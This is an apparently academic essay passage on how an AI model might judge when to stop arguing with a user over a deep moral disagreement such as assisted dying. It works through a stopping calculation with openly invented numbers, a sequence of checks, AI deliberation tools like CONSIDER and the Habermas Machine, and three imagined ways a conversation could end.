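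Godden (2013), in a commentary on Campolo, compares the two positions and finds that they differ mainly over whether people can recognize a deep disagreement while they are in one. He thinks they sometimes can, and cites Wittgenstein's remarks about a believer in Judgement Day. Wittgenstein did not share the belief but felt unable to contradict it, because nothing he would normally call evidence seemed relevant to it. He could see this without first trying every argument.

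If Godden is right, Adams asks for too much. But the example is unusual, because Wittgenstein wasn't sure that he and the believer understood each other. The user and their sister understand each other quite well and clearly disagree. Most disputes that reach an assistant are probably like theirs, not obviously deep or ordinary.

### Stopping without being certain

An assistant can stop arguing about a moral question without being certain that the disagreement is bedrock. Each failed attempt to resolve the dispute makes bedrock disagreement more likely, just as each room searched for lost keys without success makes it more likely that they were left on the train. Someone looking for keys will sensibly stop before taking up the floorboards, when another search no longer seems worth the trouble, and an assistant can use the same test to decide whether to try another argument.

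A calculation can illustrate this, though the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that 30 percent of the disputes that look like this one are bedrock. In the other 70 percent, each good attempt to make progress has a 0.25 chance of success. In a bedrock dispute, no attempt succeeds. After *n* failed attempts, the chance that the dispute is bedrock is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75ⁿ)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 conversations are bedrock disagreements and 700 are ordinary disputes. Each attempt settles a quarter of the ordinary disputes that remain, so about 221 are left after four attempts. All 300 bedrock disagreements also remain, and they make up about 58 percent of the 521 unsettled conversations.

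| Failed attempts | Chance that the dispute is bedrock | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Now suppose that a success is worth 1 and that each round uses up 0.1 worth of the user's time and patience. Another attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success is above 0.1. After four failures the chance is still just above 0.1, so the assistant should try once more. If the fifth attempt fails, the chance is no longer above 0.1 and will only fall further, so the assistant should stop.

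Adams is right that the assistant doesn't know which kind of dispute it is leaving, and under this rule it will sometimes stop too early. When it stops, the chance that the dispute is bedrock is 0.64, so in more than a third of the conversations that get this far, a further argument could still have worked. But by then the assistant has settled about three quarters of the disputes that could be settled, and it has avoided arguing for hours with everyone else.

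The result depends heavily on the quality of the arguments. If each one has only a 0.05 chance of success in an ordinary dispute, eight failures raise the chance of bedrock from 0.30 to just 0.39, so a user's rejection of eight poor arguments is hardly any evidence about what their view rests on. Even the first argument isn't worth making, since its chance of success is less than 0.04 once the possibility of bedrock is included. An assistant that has nothing better to offer should therefore stop at once, but it should not tell the user that they have reached bedrock, because it has only run out of arguments.

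Repeating a good argument is no better. The formula assumes that each attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the assistant makes one argument and then rewords it three times, the rewordings would probably fail even in an ordinary dispute, because whatever made the user reject the first version applies to the others. These four failures count as roughly one, so the chance of bedrock is about 0.36, not the 0.58 that four independent failures would give. Attempts need to differ in kind, so that each could succeed where the previous ones had no chance.

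Changing the other numbers moves the stopping point a lot. If bedrock disputes are rare, as Caprioglio Panizza thinks, the starting chance that a dispute is bedrock might be 0.1, and the assistant should stop after the tenth failure instead of the fifth. If the penalty for each round is only 0.05, perhaps because the user said "change my mind" and is enjoying the argument, it should stop after the eighth. Doubling the value of a success has the same effect as halving the penalty, so it makes sense to persist longer with the father who reads his daughter's messages, because she would benefit too.

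The model also simplifies in ways that no choice of numbers can fix:

- It treats a whole dispute as either bedrock or not, although one part of it may be bedrock and another part not.
- It counts only what happens during the conversation, so it misses delayed changes of mind.
- It keeps the cost of a round fixed, although the tenth challenge to a person's deepest convictions is probably harder to bear than the first.
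- It assumes that the assistant can estimate its chances, when models have done little better than guess at which arguments change people's minds.

The calculation is mainly useful for showing which failures count as evidence, and why it can be reasonable to stop arguing while still in doubt. An assistant should not act on the resulting figure as if it were a measurement.

### An order of checks

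If attempts have to differ in kind, an assistant needs a list of kinds. Suppose a user's mother is in a condition like Schiavo's, and the user says that removing her feeding tube would be starving her, which is always wrong. The assistant could work through the following checks, in this order:

1. **Facts.** It asks what the user thinks would happen to their mother. They may believe that she would feel hunger for days. Her doctors can say what is known about this, and a user who feared her suffering more than anything else might change their mind.
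2. **Words.** It asks what would be wrong with removing the tube, without using the word "starving", as in Chalmers's method. The user might answer that she would die for lack of something they could easily have given her. That objection doesn't depend on the word.
3. **Consistency.** It asks whether doctors may ever switch off a ventilator, which also provides something the patient can't live without. The user might say that a ventilator is medical treatment, whereas food is a basic human need. Opponents of removing Schiavo's tube drew much the same distinction.
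4. **Supposed changes of fact.** It applies Sen's test, asking the user to suppose that their mother had signed instructions refusing a feeding tube, or that she could never become aware of anything again.
5. **A provisional statement.** If the user's view has survived all this, the assistant says what seems to remain, and stops.

Facts come first because a correction may take only a sentence and can end the dispute. Words come before consistency because two judgements can seem to conflict when the user is only using a word in two senses. Suppositions work best near the end, since the assistant has to know which beliefs the user holds before asking them to imagine giving one up. This order is a proposal, not an experimental finding, and an assistant shouldn't follow it mechanically. If a late answer contains a new factual claim, as the user's did in the assisted-dying exchange, the assistant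 should go back to the facts.

A check can be a question instead of an argument. "What do you think would happen?" is easier to hear than a counterexample, and it may burden the user less than the 0.1 assumed in the calculation.

The last step is where the assistant is most likely to overstate what it has found. It could say, "You think nobody should withhold food from her, even if she asked for that in advance. Other people think her instructions should decide. I don't have another argument I expect to help, but if you learn something new about her wishes or her condition, it would be worth looking at this again." This reply describes what the user has said so far and mentions what could reopen the question, without claiming that the user's principle can never change or that there is no right answer.

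### Ways of stopping

The best way for an assistant to stop arguing is usually to name the commitments on which people differ, because nobody has to give up a view. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar outcome for groups, in which common ground can be a statement that the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another. This gives members something definite to vote on or negotiate about. The main weakness of this approach is that the assistant may describe the commitments wrongly, so it should ask the user to correct it.

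An assistant could instead suggest that everyone suspend judgement. This suits a factual question with poor evidence, but Henderson's objection to Feldman is especially strong for decisions about a patient's care. Two people who both become unsure whether to remove a feeding tube must still either remove it or leave it in, and their shared doubt gives them no basis for choosing.

Suspending judgement can also hinder inquiry, as Lougheed (2018) argues in *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*. In the 19th century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had medical students wash their hands in chlorinated lime before delivering babies, and cases of childbed fever in his division fell to 1.27 percent. Most of his profession rejected his explanation. Lougheed thinks that if Semmelweis had deferred to them, he probably would not have written the book defending it, so it was reasonable for him to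 keep his belief even though so many of his peers disagreed.

The example favors Lougheed's argument, since people tend to remember the stubborn researchers who turned out to be right. It also concerns a question that later evidence could settle, unlike the question of whether a life is ours to end, and Lougheed limits the argument to research. Still, the argument suggests that an assistant shouldn't press a user to abandon a principle merely because thoughtful people reject it, since the user may be the person who keeps a good argument from being lost.

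People who can't agree on a principle may still be able to compromise on what to do. A legislature divided over assisted dying could keep it illegal but create a lesser offence for someone who ends a life out of compassion. The user, who is no longer sure it should be a crime, might accept that. Their sister probably wouldn't, if she thinks a dying person has a right to choose.

Adams has a good objection to some compromises. Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient both a breathing tube through the neck and a feeding tube, and the family refuses both. An ethics committee could persuade each side to accept one tube, but they were all supposed to be deciding what was best for the patient, and one tube may be worse for her than both or neither. Devolder and Douglas, in *The Epistemic Costs of Compromise in Bioethics*, note that people often look down on those who defend compromise positions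 on abortion or euthanasia, and ask whether there is a principled reason to do so. One plausible reason is that a compromise can be mistaken for a conclusion. If an assistant presents a compromise as what the arguments support, when it is really what two camps might put up with, it misleads the user about the arguments.

As an easier compromise, the user and their sister can both ask their father what he is afraid of and make sure he gets proper pain relief, without first deciding whether he may choose to die.

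Björkholm considers a more ambitious strategy called *conversational pretense*. One person accepts some of the other's beliefs and norms for the sake of the conversation, then argues from these to a conclusion they sincerely hold. For example, someone who doesn't believe in souls might talk as if souls existed and argue that abortion is still sometimes permissible. This restarts the argument on the other person's terms rather than ending it, and can open up questions that the two could not otherwise discuss.

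She raises three difficulties with arguing from inside the other person's worldview. Changing one belief may achieve little if the rest of the person's belief system stays in place. The strategy may also be disrespectful, because it deceives the other person or uses them as a means to an end. And it may work only where it is least needed, since it requires understanding the other worldview fairly well, which may not be the case in a very deep disagreement.

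Deception is the most serious of these for an assistant. Björkholm replies that the aim can be benevolent, to help someone see that their own values don't lead where they thought. An assistant can do that without pretending to share those values. If it tells the user, "As someone who also believes that life is sacred, I'd still allow this," it is probably lying, and the user may give its opinion extra weight as a result. It could make the same argument openly by saying, "Suppose you're right that a life isn't ours to end. Would that rule out a patient's refusing food?"

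The third difficulty may be smaller for a language model, which is trained on a great deal of writing by people of many outlooks. But it could still produce fluent arguments from premises that this user doesn't hold.

### Tools built for disagreement

CONSIDER, the prototype that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues described in 2026, already includes several of these steps. It is a one-to-one tool for divisive moral issues, and it divides the work among separate AI agents, built on Meta's Llama 3, in five stages:

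1. The user chooses a topic, such as war, and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a particular conflict was justified.
2. An agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values and commitments that are not negotiable.
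4. A third agent argues with the user from that profile. Its instructions include working out whether they disagree about facts or about which moral commitment should come first.
5. Other agents analyze the transcript and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they didn't, and where they might have agreed on matters they never discussed.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues separated the second and third stages from the argument because a single agent might gradually adopt the user's wording and give in. A fixed profile should make the opponent steadier. The confirmed summary and the closing list resemble a provisional statement, and an ordinary assistant could copy both.

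The prototype is weakest at checking facts, which should come first. It can't search for evidence, so it may fail to correct a false claim. Its developers partly work around this by having it ask about a user's evidence without necessarily disputing it. This is courteous, but it could make a factual dispute look like a conflict of values.

There is also no evidence yet about how the tool affects users. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed its risks. One is that users will treat the conversation as a contest, especially if the opponent never concedes a point. But an opponent that concedes too easily gives them nothing to think about. Another risk is that challenging a view tied to someone's identity may only strengthen it. The experts also worried that people who often see an AI summarize their values might start to think in its words. This risk applies to any assistant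 that names a user's commitments, and is a reason to use the person's own phrases where possible.

Earlier work aimed to help groups reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding by talking. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the winners. The members vote, write criticisms of the winning statement, and receive a revised set of statements.

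Across 5,734 participants, people preferred these statements to ones that human mediators had written, and their views often moved closer together. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that people preferred the AI's statements in 56 percent of cases, and that groups without a mediator did not become less divided. The AI's statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did, but included the minority's position about equally well. In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after it processed the criticisms.

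A 56 percent preference is a modest advantage over human mediators, although the system takes seconds and they take several minutes. The convergence is more interesting, but it doesn't show that anyone changed what they value most.

A system that searches for wording everyone will endorse also runs the risk Campolo described, because vague wording is the easiest to endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Participants have some protection because they can criticize a vague statement in the second round. The system could also produce something else, such as an accurate list of the points on which a group is divided.

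### Three endings

The assisted-dying exchange could end in at least three ways.

In the first, the assistant stops when the user says that a life simply isn't ours to end. It says that this is clearly a deeply held value, that thoughtful people disagree about it, and that it respects the user's view. This is polite and mostly true, but the assistant hasn't asked whether the principle depends on a belief in God, how it applies to a patient who refuses a ventilator, or what the user fears would be lost. The user leaves believing that their opposition to the law follows directly from their principle. That weekend they tell their sister that even the AI thinks the two of them just have different values, and that ends the discussion.

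In the second, the assistant asks all of those questions. The user says they are no longer sure assisted dying should be a crime, and the assistant takes this as a sign that they are about to give up the rest of their view. It describes a ventilator on a timer that somebody has to reset every morning, and asks whether letting the timer run out would be killing. The question is worth asking because it tests the user's distinction between an illness that causes a death and a person who does. The user thinks about it and answers that it depends on why nobody reset the timer.

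The assistant next brings up a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, a patient who stops eating, and doses of morphine that might shorten a life, then repeats the ventilator argument in slightly different words. The user's answers shrink from a few sentences to "I suppose so". When they finally type, "Fine, you're right," the assistant thanks them for keeping an open mind. But they last gave a new reason four arguments earlier, in reply to the timer, and a reader of the transcript would have no reason to think they had changed their mind about anything since.

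In the third, the assistant also asks about the timer, and notices that the answer fits the principle the user has stated, that nobody may deliberately cause a death. The principle has now held up against everything the assistant has tried. As a last check, the assistant asks whether the user could really believe in the future it had them imagine, in which nobody valued sick people any less. The user says, "Not completely. I can say the words."

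The assistant is careful about how much it claims. "Your view on whether assisted dying should be a crime seems to depend on how people would come to treat the sick," it says. "You could look for evidence about that from places that allow it. Your view that it's wrong doesn't seem to depend on that, though you found that hard to imagine, so I may be mistaken. You think nobody may deliberately cause a death, even their own. Many people who support assisted dying think a dying person may end their own life. I don't have another argument that I expect to help. Have I described your view fairly?"

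The user says that "may" makes it sound like a library rule. They mean that a life isn't something a person gets to finish with. The assistant repeats this in the user's words without arguing. It offers to look for the evidence or help them think about what to say to their sister, and mentions that the user hasn't yet said what she is most afraid of. The user doesn't know. They say they'll ask her on Sunday, then ask whether their father's new painkillers could be keeping him awake.
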